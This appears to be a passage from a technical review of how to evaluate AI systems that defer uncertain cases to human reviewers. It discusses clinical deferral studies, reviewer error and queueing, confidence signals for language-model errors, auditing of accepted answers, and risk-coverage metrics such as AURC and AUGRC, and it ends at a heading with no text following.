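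Hospitals often can't modify a diagnostic model they have bought, so CoDoC leaves it unchanged and adds a small second model whose only input is the diagnostic model's confidence score. To fit this second model, the researchers collected cases with the diagnostic model's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test. They estimated whether the diagnostic model or the clinicians did better at each score, and deferred at the scores where the clinicians did better. Because disease is rare (243 cancers among the 12,169 UK cases used for fitting), they smoothed the estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cases could not determine when to defer.

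The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers check each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. That process found 67.6% of the cancers and cleared 96.1% of the women without cancer. When Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC to reduce false alarms, it found 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, with 1.4 fewer human readings per woman. In their abstract, they report 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians, although the drop in false positives calculated from the rounded percentages is nearer 20%.

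When tuned to find more cancers, CoDoC found 71.0% of cancers, but its false-alarm rate was 4.9%, compared with 3.9% for double reading, so about a quarter more women without cancer were called back. The study still counted CoDoC as no worse than double reading on false alarms because it allowed a margin of 5 percentage points.

On a US dataset, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised the share of women correctly cleared from 84.5% to 90.9%. The test set held only about 30 cancers, so CoDoC and the radiologists each missed one. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral strategy based on the confidence score could have helped significantly.

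All of these results are retrospective. The clinicians had read the images in ordinary practice, rather than being sent only the cases where the software was weak. Google DeepMind (2023) called the settings "hypothetical".

The closest evidence from live screening is *PRAIM Studie*, which compared AI-supported double reading of mammograms with standard double reading. The AI group had a higher cancer detection rate without a worse recall rate, and 64.5% of its biopsies found cancer, compared with 59.2% in the control group. These results are encouraging for AI in screening, but they provide little evidence about deferral because the AI supported the readers rather than replacing them on the cases where its confidence was high.

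*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for staging liver fibrosis that builds on CoDoC. The new system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0% on its test sets. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis, a difference that makes deferral worthwhile.

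Other studies defer cases but don't have a reviewer decide them. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, report 84.4% accuracy on the 72.3% of 5,000 clinical notes that their system accepted, against 71.5% when it accepted them all. They leave tests with clinicians to future work. From these figures, the model was right on about 38% of the notes it deferred, so almost any clinician would do better. The accuracy of the whole system would be about 83% if clinicians were right on 80% of the deferred notes and 89% if they were right on all of them, but nobody has measured how often they are right.

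### What to measure about the reviewers

The e in the deferral rule is the reviewers' error rate on deferred cases, which are usually harder than the rest. A hospital is more likely to know the reviewers' error rate on all cases. In the 1,000-case example, suppose an audit of ordinary work shows that reviewers are wrong 3% of the time. The evaluator would predict a total cost of 3,600. If the same reviewers are wrong on 12% of the deferred cases, the true cost is 5,400, which is 400 more than deferring nothing would cost.

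The mix of cases a system defers can also affect reviewers' accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports that the balance of classes in the training data affected which cases every tested method deferred. In its user study, participants who received mostly one class were less accurate on that class. An exploratory analysis suggests this happened because people became more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical answers. An evaluator should therefore test reviewers on the mix of cases the system will send them, in a realistic order. Adding a few cases of the rarer class might help, but would require some extra reviews.

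#### Anchoring on the model's answer

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may agree with it too readily. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking the paperwork behind court judgments against debtors. It compared how often assisted reviewers corrected a wrong AI recommendation with how often unassisted reviewers got the same cases right. Assisted reviewers tended to rely too much on the wrong recommendations, but the differences were small.

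Small differences can still matter when the deferred cases contain many model errors. If m is the model's error rate on those cases, k the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and o the share of its correct answers that they wrongly overrule, then for a yes-or-no question

$$e = m(1-k) + (1-m)\,o.$$

In the 1,000-case example, m is 0.15. If reviewers correct half of the model's errors (k = 0.5) and wrongly overrule 2% of its correct answers (o = 0.02), e is 0.092. The total cost is then 4,840, so deferral saves almost nothing compared with full automation. Both k and o are easy to measure by showing the model's answer to a random half of the reviewers and hiding it from the rest.

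Withholding a model's prediction can change which errors the human reviewer makes. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed patients with help from a model that could withhold its prediction. The model's average accuracy was 10% on the 28 predictions the researchers chose to withhold and 91% on the other 107. Withholding the bad predictions reduced the overall harm from clinicians trusting them, but it increased false negatives. An evaluator who weighted a missed disease twenty times as heavily as a false alarm could easily reach the opposite conclusion about whether the system helped, so evaluations need to count the two kinds of error separately.

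#### Limits on reviewers' time

The deferral rule assumes a reviewer is always available. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that, when there is time for only k reviews, the cheapest policy is to rank cases by how much a review is expected to save and defer the top k, stopping early if the expected saving reaches zero. Each extra review is then expected to save no more than the one before it. If the last review in the budget saves 12 on average after its fee, the hospital would gain by paying for another, even at a somewhat higher fee.

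Deferred cases also wait. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, treat the reviewers as a queue, which stays stable only if

$$\frac{\text{cases per day} \times \text{share deferred}}{\text{reviewers} \times \text{reviews each can do per day}} < 1.$$

If 20% of 1,000 daily cases are deferred, five reviewers who can each do 40 a day would have a growing backlog. Their capacity equals the average load, but they can't use idle time on a quiet day to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. A sixth reviewer brings the load down to 83% of capacity.

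*Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of this waiting to the cost of review, since time spent on one draft delays all the others. If the delay costs 3 per case, C<sub>r</sub> rises from 5 to 8 and the threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.89. The waiting cost depends on how many cases the system defers, so the operator has to work out the two together. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that tired reviewers make more mistakes, but their cost model keeps the error rate constant.

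### The causal effect of deferring

A deferring system can score well because its model is good, regardless of what the reviewers contribute. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) separates the reviewers' contribution from the model's by treating deferral like a medical treatment and comparing each deferred case's outcome with what it would have been without deferral.

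The effect of deferral is simple to measure if the software records its own answer before deferring. It is the reviewers' accuracy on the deferred cases minus the model's accuracy on the same cases. In the 1,000-case example, this is 95% − 85%, or 10 percentage points. The accuracy of the whole system rises by only 2 points, from 95% to 97%, because the software defers a fifth of the cases.

Sometimes the evaluator has only one answer for each case, because the model may not run on cases that go to people or an outside auditor may not be allowed to see its answers. The evaluator can then compare cases just on either side of the threshold, which should be almost equally difficult. If reviewers are right on 96% of the cases just below it and the model is right on 91% of those just above, deferral raises accuracy by about 5 percentage points at the threshold. Economists call this a regression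 discontinuity design. It assumes that both accuracies change smoothly near the threshold, which data can sometimes refute but never confirm.

The same comparison helps set the threshold. If reviews were free, the best threshold would be where reviewers and the model are equally accurate. With a fee, reviewers should be more accurate than the model at the threshold by C<sub>r</sub>/C<sub>e</sub>, which is 5 percentage points if a review costs 5 and an error costs 100. The system should defer more cases if the gap is larger than this and fewer if it is smaller.

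Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real datasets. In hate speech detection, the best method raised accuracy on the deferred cases by about 30 points when 10% of cases were deferred. On chest X-rays, the largest gain was 21 points, with 20% deferred.

In classifying galaxies, people did worse than the model once the system deferred more than about 30% of cases. Deferring 10% or 20% appeared to gain 7 to 10 points, but these estimates did not meet the study's significance threshold of p < 0.000075. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not have improved on full automation. This conclusion seems too strong, since the estimates are positive and the threshold was very strict.

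The X-ray gains also differed by sex. Deferral raised accuracy by up to 26 points for male patients, while the gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that women gain nothing, but a hospital would want to know about the difference, which the overall figure doesn't show.

Most results at the threshold were not significant on the real datasets, partly because few cases lie close to any one threshold. The framework also assumes that deferring one case does not affect how well people handle another. Long queues and long runs of similar cases break that assumption, so the effect measured at one deferral rate may not hold at a much higher one.

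### Scoring the joint system

READY, a framework from the company Scale AI, starts with a target for the whole system and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, define reliability as

$$R = \text{coverage} \times \text{accuracy on accepted cases} + (1-\text{coverage}) \times \text{reviewers' accuracy}.$$

They choose the threshold on one half of the cases, freeze it, and check on the other half that a cautious lower estimate of R still meets the target.

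The test used 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen AI agents each gave a verdict and a confidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, both since superseded, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, mainly because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

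Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to review. Its confidence scores took only five different values, so few thresholds were available. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it did not qualify because its lower estimate was 72.5%.

Comparing systems at a single reliability target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. But Qwen needed human review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest available threshold raised reliability to 87.4%, far above the target. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

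No human reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, whichever cases they received, although they note that the real figure may vary with the threshold. They also report the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify: 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. These may be the most useful numbers in the study, because a hospital can compare its own reviewers' accuracy with them. Luna is a risky choice because it would no longer qualify if reviewers were just over a percentage point less accurate than assumed.

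Choosing an arrangement by a reliability target can also give a different result from choosing by cost. If each error costs 100 and each review costs 5, Sonnet 5's policy costs about 15.9 per case and GPT-5.4's about 19.2. Sending every case to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time costs 15. At those prices, the hospital should use neither policy, even though both meet the target.

Singh and colleagues set the cost of a false alarm at 1 and a miss at 10, whether the model or the reviewer makes the mistake, and test a range of review fees. Their benchmark covers 15 datasets in which the important class is rare, including card fraud and lorry brake failures. They use conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers with statistical guarantees instead of a single answer, and they defer a case unless the set contains exactly one answer.

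They also calculate the highest review fee at which deferral still pays:

$$C_r^{*} = \frac{\text{cost of errors without deferral} - \text{cost of automatic errors with deferral}}{\text{share of cases deferred}}.$$

This formula assumes that reviewers make no errors, so the result would be lower with real reviewers. Singh and colleagues estimate that savings persist as long as reviewers are wrong on fewer than 18% of cases.

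Their results are harder to use than their formula. Their summary table gives the main method an average cost of 0.021 per case, against 0.340 for an ordinary cost-based threshold with no deferral. But the method defers 71.9% of cases, and 0.021 can't include the fees for reviewing them. At a fee of 0.5 per review, they would add about 0.36 and bring the total to 0.38, which is worse than not deferring. The formula gives a break-even fee of about 0.44.

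Elsewhere, the paper reports a cost of 0.313 with deferral and 0.510 without it at the same fee of 0.5, a saving of 38.6%. It does not explain why the cost without deferral is 0.510 here but 0.340 in the table. Against 0.340, the saving would be only 8%.

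## Testing whether confident errors can be detected

In the 1,000-case example, a second signal would help if it could pick out a small, error-prone group from the 800 accepted answers. Reviewing 100 answers is about as bad as making 10 errors, so a group of 100 must contain at least 10 of the 20 confident errors for the review to be worthwhile. A random 100 would contain 2.5 on average, so the signal has to find errors at four times the rate of chance or better, among answers that have already passed one confidence check.

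### Four signals and the errors they miss

**Token probability.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token as it goes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Long answers multiply more numbers and come out lower, so researchers often average the logarithms instead:

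$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{question and earlier tokens}),$$

where T is the number of tokens and a low value means high confidence. This signal is almost free, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But it measures how predictable the wording is. It misses false statements that come out in predictable wording, such as a popular misconception. It also gives false alarms, because a correct answer with several natural phrasings has to share its probability among them.

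**Agreement over repeated samples.** The evaluator asks the same question several times, with the model set to vary its output. A second, smaller model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of samples in group k, the *semantic entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when ten sampled answers share one meaning, 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. Estienne and colleagues show why grouping answers by meaning helps. If an answer is simply right or wrong, the relevant confidence is the probability of its meaning, however it is phrased.

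They also show that entropy is the ideal signal for a different kind of loss, so it can rank cases in the wrong order when answers are scored as right or wrong. If six of ten samples agree and the other four each give a different answer, the entropy is 1.23. This is higher than for the five–five split, although the leading answer has more support. For right-or-wrong scoring, the share of samples in the largest group is the better signal. Neither measure detects an error that the model repeats in every sample.

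**Stated confidence.** The evaluator asks the model to give a probability that its answer is correct, or shows it the answer and asks whether it is true. This works even when a company provides access only to the model's text. However, whatever led the model to a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer. The true-or-false check is much more useful on some tasks than on others. Estienne and colleagues found that, with a small Ministral model, the check scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 90% of the time on trivia questions, but only 51% of the time on a multiple-choice exam, compared with 50% for random scoring.

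A **trained error detector** is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right or wrong, after training on answers that have already been marked. Its input is often the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer, so it can learn signs of error that don't appear in the output. It misses kinds of error absent from its training data, and it learns any mistakes in the marks. Some detectors use only the activations from before the model writes its first word. They can recognise questions the model tends to get wrong, but they give right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

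### Wrong answers with zero entropy

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested these signals on four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test used 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exams). For each question, each model gave one answer to be marked and ten more for computing semantic entropy. The error detector was a logistic regression on the model's activations just before the answer began.

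The best signal depended on the model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy ranked a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one 88% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 81% for the detector. For Qwen3 4B, the detector did better, at 89% compared with 84% for entropy.

Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, meaning that all ten samples agreed. Some of these answers were correct and others were wrong, so no entropy threshold could separate them. The detector gave the same answers a range of risk scores, and the wrong ones often scored higher.

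Phillips and colleagues therefore fed both signals into a second logistic regression to produce one risk score. They judged it partly by whether an operator could rely on it to meet a chosen error rate. For targets from 5% to 30%, they set the threshold on one part of the data, measured the error rate among accepted answers on another, and averaged the gap between the target and actual rates. The table gives that gap in percentage points, averaged over the four models in their detailed results. The entropy probe is a classifier that takes little compute because it predicts semantic entropy from the activations, without the ten extra samples.

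| Signal | TriviaQA: alone | with detector | BioASQ: alone | with detector | MedicalQA: alone | with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 18.9 | 6.2 | 27.8 | 15.8 | 55.3 | 52.8 |
| Entropy probe | 8.3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 17.9 | 55.1 | 49.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 8.4 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 15.6 | 41.1 | 49.4 |

Strict error targets were the hardest to meet. Ministral 8B got about half of the BioASQ questions right. With the entropy-based signals, which for Phillips and colleagues include token probability, no threshold brought its error rate below 15% while still accepting a useful share of answers. Raising the threshold didn't help, because confident errors remained among the last answers accepted. Thresholds tuned for a strict target therefore gave actual error rates well above it. Adding the detector lowered the minimum error rate and brought actual rates closer to their targets.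 The average gap fell from 18.7 points to 7.0 for token probability, but only from 7.1 to 6.1 for semantic entropy.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the detector with entropy generally beats entropy alone. That holds for the two signals that need less computation, but the case against full semantic entropy is weaker than the title suggests. Across the 12 pairs of model and question set, adding the detector to semantic entropy narrowed the gap from the target in five and widened it in seven. The gap widened most for Ministral on MedicalQA, from 19.6 to 53.2 points, followed by Qwen on BioASQ, from 19.7 to 38.9. Even for Qwen on TriviaQA, where zero-entropy errors were clearly visible, the combined score missed its targets by more (7.7 points, up from 4.5), although it ranked answers better (91%, up from 84%).

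Some of this is noise, since each test set had only about 150 questions. The MedicalQA figures are also hard to interpret because no model got more than 24% of those questions right, and the metric uses the model's ordinary error rate when a system accepts no answers. A system that sensibly declined every question would therefore score very badly.

On this evidence, a detector is well worth adding to token probability. On TriviaQA, the two together came closer to their targets than semantic entropy did, without generating ten extra answers. Evaluators need to test whether a detector improves on full semantic entropy for the model in question. All the answers were short, and much larger models may fail in other ways.

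### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Ten identical wrong answers might only mean that the model never learned the fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors that ignorance could not explain. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on all six attempts. When they asked the same questions inside a longer prompt, some of the answers were wrong. In one version of the prompt, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student named Bob tries his best on a test that he only needs to pass.

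Wrong answers counted as certain if they passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of errors did, depending on the model and on whether certainty was measured by token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy. Tuning a model to follow instructions made its errors look more certain. In the child version, about a fifth of the basic Mistral model's errors had a probability above 0.5, while about a fifth of the tuned model's errors were at 0.9 or more. A model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 9 billion.

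The certain errors recurred on the same questions across prompts more often than chance would predict. For the tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions with a certain error under either prompt had one under both, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. Simhi and colleagues also tried three published filters that withhold uncertain answers. All three let many errors through, and the one based on repeated sampling let through the most.

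The researchers picked prompts that cause mistakes and left out questions the models couldn't answer, so the 10% to 40% is not a share of all errors in ordinary use. The errors they studied all came from questions that the model answered correctly in a plainer form. Asking a question in several different ways might therefore reveal a disagreement that repeating the same prompt would not, though the researchers didn't test this.

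One possible cause of confident errors is that a model treats a familiar name as a sign that it has the answer. In 2025, Anthropic traced the computations inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that the model declined to speculate by default, and answered only when features that respond to well-known people and things, such as Michael Jordan, inhibited that default. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the technical paper on the same work, reports that misfires of this mechanism can cause hallucinations. For example, the model may recognise the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy without being able to name a paper he wrote. Recognising the name inhibits the default, so the model gives a title instead of saying that it doesn't know.

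This evidence comes from one old model and explains only some hallucinations, but it gives evaluators a reason to test detectors on obscure questions about famous people. A detector trained mostly on easy questions about famous people and hard questions about unknown people could learn to measure fame instead of correctness. It would then fail on obscure questions about famous ones.

Changes in the facts cause another kind of repeated error. For the 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the sensitive civic topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

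A chatbot could give the same outdated benefit rate in ten samples taken in one afternoon, and their entropy would be zero even though the answer is wrong. Asking again on other days is a better check, and Full Fact did find answers that changed over time, but this would still miss an answer that was outdated every time. Only comparing the answer with a current source would catch that error. Full Fact recorded no confidence scores, so its "confidence problem" refers to how the chatbots present their answers.

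### Errors outside the model's experience

All four signals depend on the data a model or detector has already been given. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) distinguishes a model's "known unknowns", the cases on which it has low confidence, from its "unknown unknowns", the cases on which it is confident and wrong. Its example is software that finds web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them.

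Random checks rarely find confident errors. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the software misses 5% of those, one page in 20,000 contains hate speech that the software missed. A team checking 20,000 random pages would expect to find one such page and about 1,000 harmless pages marked as hateful. Checking low-confidence pages finds more errors for the same effort, but those errors are by definition known unknowns rather than confident errors.

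Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people online to find pages that the software would misclassify. In the first versions, participants sent in harmless pages that the software marked as hateful, because those were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and claimed the software was wrong. The researchers then set a separate task for each kind of error and made the payment proportional to the software's confidence, up to 50 cents for an error made with full confidence.

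For hate speech, the software was wrong about 27% of the players' pages, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors players found, the software had passed the page as harmless with 100% confidence. The errors players found also tended to form coherent groups, which suggests that the software was missing whole categories of page.

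Because players choose what to submit, a bounty like this can show that a type of error exists but not how common it is. Ten racist pages that the software misclassified could be ten out of a million or most of the racist pages on the web.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) explains how training data can cause these errors. If all the dogs in a model's training photographs are black and all the cats are white or brown, the model can learn to tell them apart by colour. It will then confidently label a white dog as a cat. In the paper's search method, a person labels a few confident predictions at a time, and later checks focus on the kinds of case where earlier ones found errors. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines such algorithms with paid workers. It derives simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident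 predictions. Workers then see a rule and try to think of exceptions, such as a white dog for the rule "white animals are cats".

A confidence signal can still work on data that differ from the training data. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a model to mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina and measured its uncertainty by flipping and rotating each photograph and comparing the six resulting vessel maps. On photographs like those used in training, uncertainty was higher for a wrongly labelled pixel than for a correctly labelled one 88% of the time. On two collections the model had never seen, the figure stayed above 83%, although the vessel maps became noticeably less accurate.

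That is encouraging for a hospital that buys a new camera. But the new photographs still showed ordinary retinas, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would handle a disease the model has never seen. Flipping a photograph also wouldn't expose the error with the white dog, because it doesn't change the dog's color. Maganti's preferred rule for sending few pixels to review multiplies uncertainty by one minus the model's confidence. It removed 55% of errors while deferring only 12% of pixels, but it gives low priority to high-confidence pixels, which include any confident errors.

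### Auditing the accepted answers

Since every signal misses some errors, the evaluator also needs to check the system's accepted answers directly. They fix the model and the threshold, divide the accepted answers into bands of confidence, and draw cases at random within each band. The evaluator should oversample the most confident band, because errors there are rare and a proportional sample might contain none.

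Suppose the hospital accepts 7,000 X-ray readings in a month and checks 700 of them.

| Confidence | Accepted | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 1,000 | 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 6,000 | 300 | 12 | 240 |
| All | 7,000 | 700 | 16 | 250 |

The raw error rate is 16 out of 700, or 2.3%, but this is too low because the sample contains too many of the safest readings. The correction multiplies the error rate in each band by the number of accepted cases there:

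$$\text{estimated errors} = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{w_h}{n_h},$$

where N<sub>h</sub> is the number of accepted cases in band h, n<sub>h</sub> the number checked and w<sub>h</sub> the number of errors found. The estimate is 250 errors, or 3.6% of accepted readings. (How many cases to check is a separate question, which depends on the error rate to be certified.)

If one kind of error matters most, evaluators should also divide each band by the model's answer. A model can miss pneumonia only when it reports a clear chest, so a hospital cannot learn about misses by checking accepted reports of pneumonia. Reviewers should not see the model's answer, since they tend to agree with it.

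#### Rechecking the labels

An apparent error is a disagreement between the model and a reference label. When the model is very confident and the two disagree, the label is often the one that is wrong. Suppose 1% of the labels on a set of yes-or-no cases are wrong, independently of the model. If the model errs on 0.5% of cases, about 1.5% of its answers disagree with the label, and two thirds of those disagreements come from labelling mistakes. If the model errs on 20% of cases, labelling mistakes cause only about 4% of the disagreements.

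In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) examined the most confident errors of two systems on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. For both systems, these errors were on images that were highly ambiguous or mislabeled. Such images matter most for metrics that give extra weight to confident errors, such as the area under the risk–coverage curve, because a few wrong labels can then determine which system scores better.

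Automatic marking of written answers causes the same problem on a larger scale. Estienne and colleagues compared a language model's marking with their own on 455 TriviaQA questions, after discarding ambiguous questions and those whose answers had changed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro stated its confidence along with each answer, its error rate was 7.3% under automatic marking and 3.7% under hand marking, or about 33 errors compared with 17. Roughly half of the errors counted by automatic marking were therefore not errors.

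The marking method also affected which signal looked best. For the Ministral model under automatic marking, token probability put 86% of pairs in the right order, compared with 81% for the true-or-false check. Under hand marking, the check was slightly ahead, at 90% to 88%. Phillips and colleagues also used automatic marking, and TriviaQA was one of their question sets, so some of Qwen's zero-entropy "errors" may have been correct answers. The detector's high risk scores don't rule this out, because it was trained on the same marks.

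An evaluator should therefore have a second person relabel every apparent error and a random sample of the apparent successes, without seeing the model's answer or the first label. Rechecking only the apparent errors would miss cases where the model and the first label are wrong in the same way, so it could lower the error count but never raise it.

#### Trying out a second signal

Once the labels are corrected, the evaluator can test whether another signal detects the confident errors. The test has to use only accepted answers, because a signal can look excellent over all cases by catching errors that the first threshold already defers.

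Suppose that in the hospital's audit a new detector flags 40 of the 300 readings in the lower band, including 8 of the 12 errors. A fifth of the flagged readings are wrong, twice the 10% at which review breaks even at the earlier prices. Over the whole month the detector would flag about 800 readings and catch about 160 errors, avoiding 16,000 in error costs while adding 8,000 in fees and the cost of reviewers' mistakes. Suppose it also flags 20 of the 400 readings in the top band and catches none of the four errors there. The hospital could start using the detector in the lower band, but four errors are too few to tell whether it works in the top band. More random checks would slowly provide the errors needed to find out. A bounty for confident errors could provide them faster, as long as the hospital excludes those errors from its estimate of the error rate.

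## Measuring how well confidence ranks errors

An evaluator choosing between confidence signals, such as token probability, semantic entropy and a trained detector, needs to know which one best ranks wrong answers below correct ones. Comparing the signals at one threshold isn't enough if nobody has chosen the threshold yet. Researchers therefore compute the error rate at every threshold and summarize the results in a single number. Several such summary metrics are in use, and they sometimes rank systems differently.

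### The risk–coverage curve of the ten cases

Suppose an evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, so that the system answers only rank 1, then ranks 1 and 2, and so on down to rank 10. At each step the evaluator records the selective risk and the *generalized risk*, which is the share of all cases, answered or not, that the system answers wrongly. Generalized risk equals selective risk times coverage.

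| Cases answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 100% | 2 | 0.200 | 0.2 |

The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. In this example, it stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% at the rank-4 error, falls as the system accepts more correct answers, and rises again at rank 9. Generalized risk never falls as coverage grows, because accepted errors stay accepted.

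Models A and B have identical curves because they rank the same cases in the same order. B's confidence of 0.99 in the rank-4 error doesn't affect any metric computed from the curve, and only a score that uses the numerical confidence would penalise it.

### From a curve to a number

The most common summary is the *area under the risk–coverage curve*, or AURC. It is the average of the selective-risk column:

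$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{w_k}{k},$$

where w<sub>k</sub> is the number of wrong answers among the k most confident. For the ten cases it comes to 0.131, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the selective risk to expect if somebody picks the target coverage uniformly at random.

If confidence were random, AURC would on average equal the ordinary error rate, which is 0.2 here. A perfect ordering would put the two errors at ranks 9 and 10, giving an AURC of 0.031. This minimum is above zero because full coverage includes the wrong answers. Subtracting this minimum from the AURC gives the *excess AURC*, here 0.100. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the excess as the total gap between the real curve and the curve of a perfect ordering. The paper also shows that poor ranking explains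 only part of the gap. Some cases are ambiguous, so no confidence score could predict which of them the model will get wrong.

*Failure AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random and 1 if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. The ten cases include 8 correct answers and 2 errors, which make 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Three correct answers rank above the rank-4 error and seven above the rank-9 error, so the failure AUROC is 10/16, or 0.625. The percentages given earlier for semantic entropy and for detectors, such as 88% against 81% for Llama on TriviaQA, are also failure AUROCs.

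Traub and colleagues proposed the *area under the generalized risk–coverage curve*, or AUGRC. An evaluator plots generalized risk against coverage, joins the points with straight lines from zero, and measures the area underneath, which is 0.08 for both A and B. This means that, averaged over all coverages, 8% of all cases are errors that the system accepts without review. The same number follows from accuracy (acc) and failure AUROC:

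$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\times\text{acc}\times(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

For the example, this gives 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2²/2 = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. A perfect ranking would score 0.02, and the other 0.06 comes from errors ranked above correct answers. AUGRC is also the probability that the first of two randomly drawn cases is wrong and has the higher confidence.

### How much an error counts at each rank

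Each area is a sum over the errors, and an error contributes more the higher it ranks. An error at rank k adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=k}^{N}\frac{1}{j}\ \text{ to AURC} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N^2}\ \text{ to AUGRC}.$$

| Rank of the error | Adds to AURC | Adds to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
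| 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

An error at rank 1 counts about 3.5 times as much as one at rank 5 under AURC, and about 1.7 times as much under AUGRC. The AURC ratio is larger because of the smallest answered sets. If the system gives only its most confident answer and that answer is wrong, its selective risk is 100%, while its generalized risk is only 10%.

The difference grows with the size of the test. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, prove that with unlimited data, an error at the edge of the most confident fraction u of cases has an AURC weight of −ln u, which grows without limit as u shrinks. In a test of 10,000 cases, an error on the most confident case counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking under AURC, but only twice as much under AUGRC.

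### The dispute over confident errors

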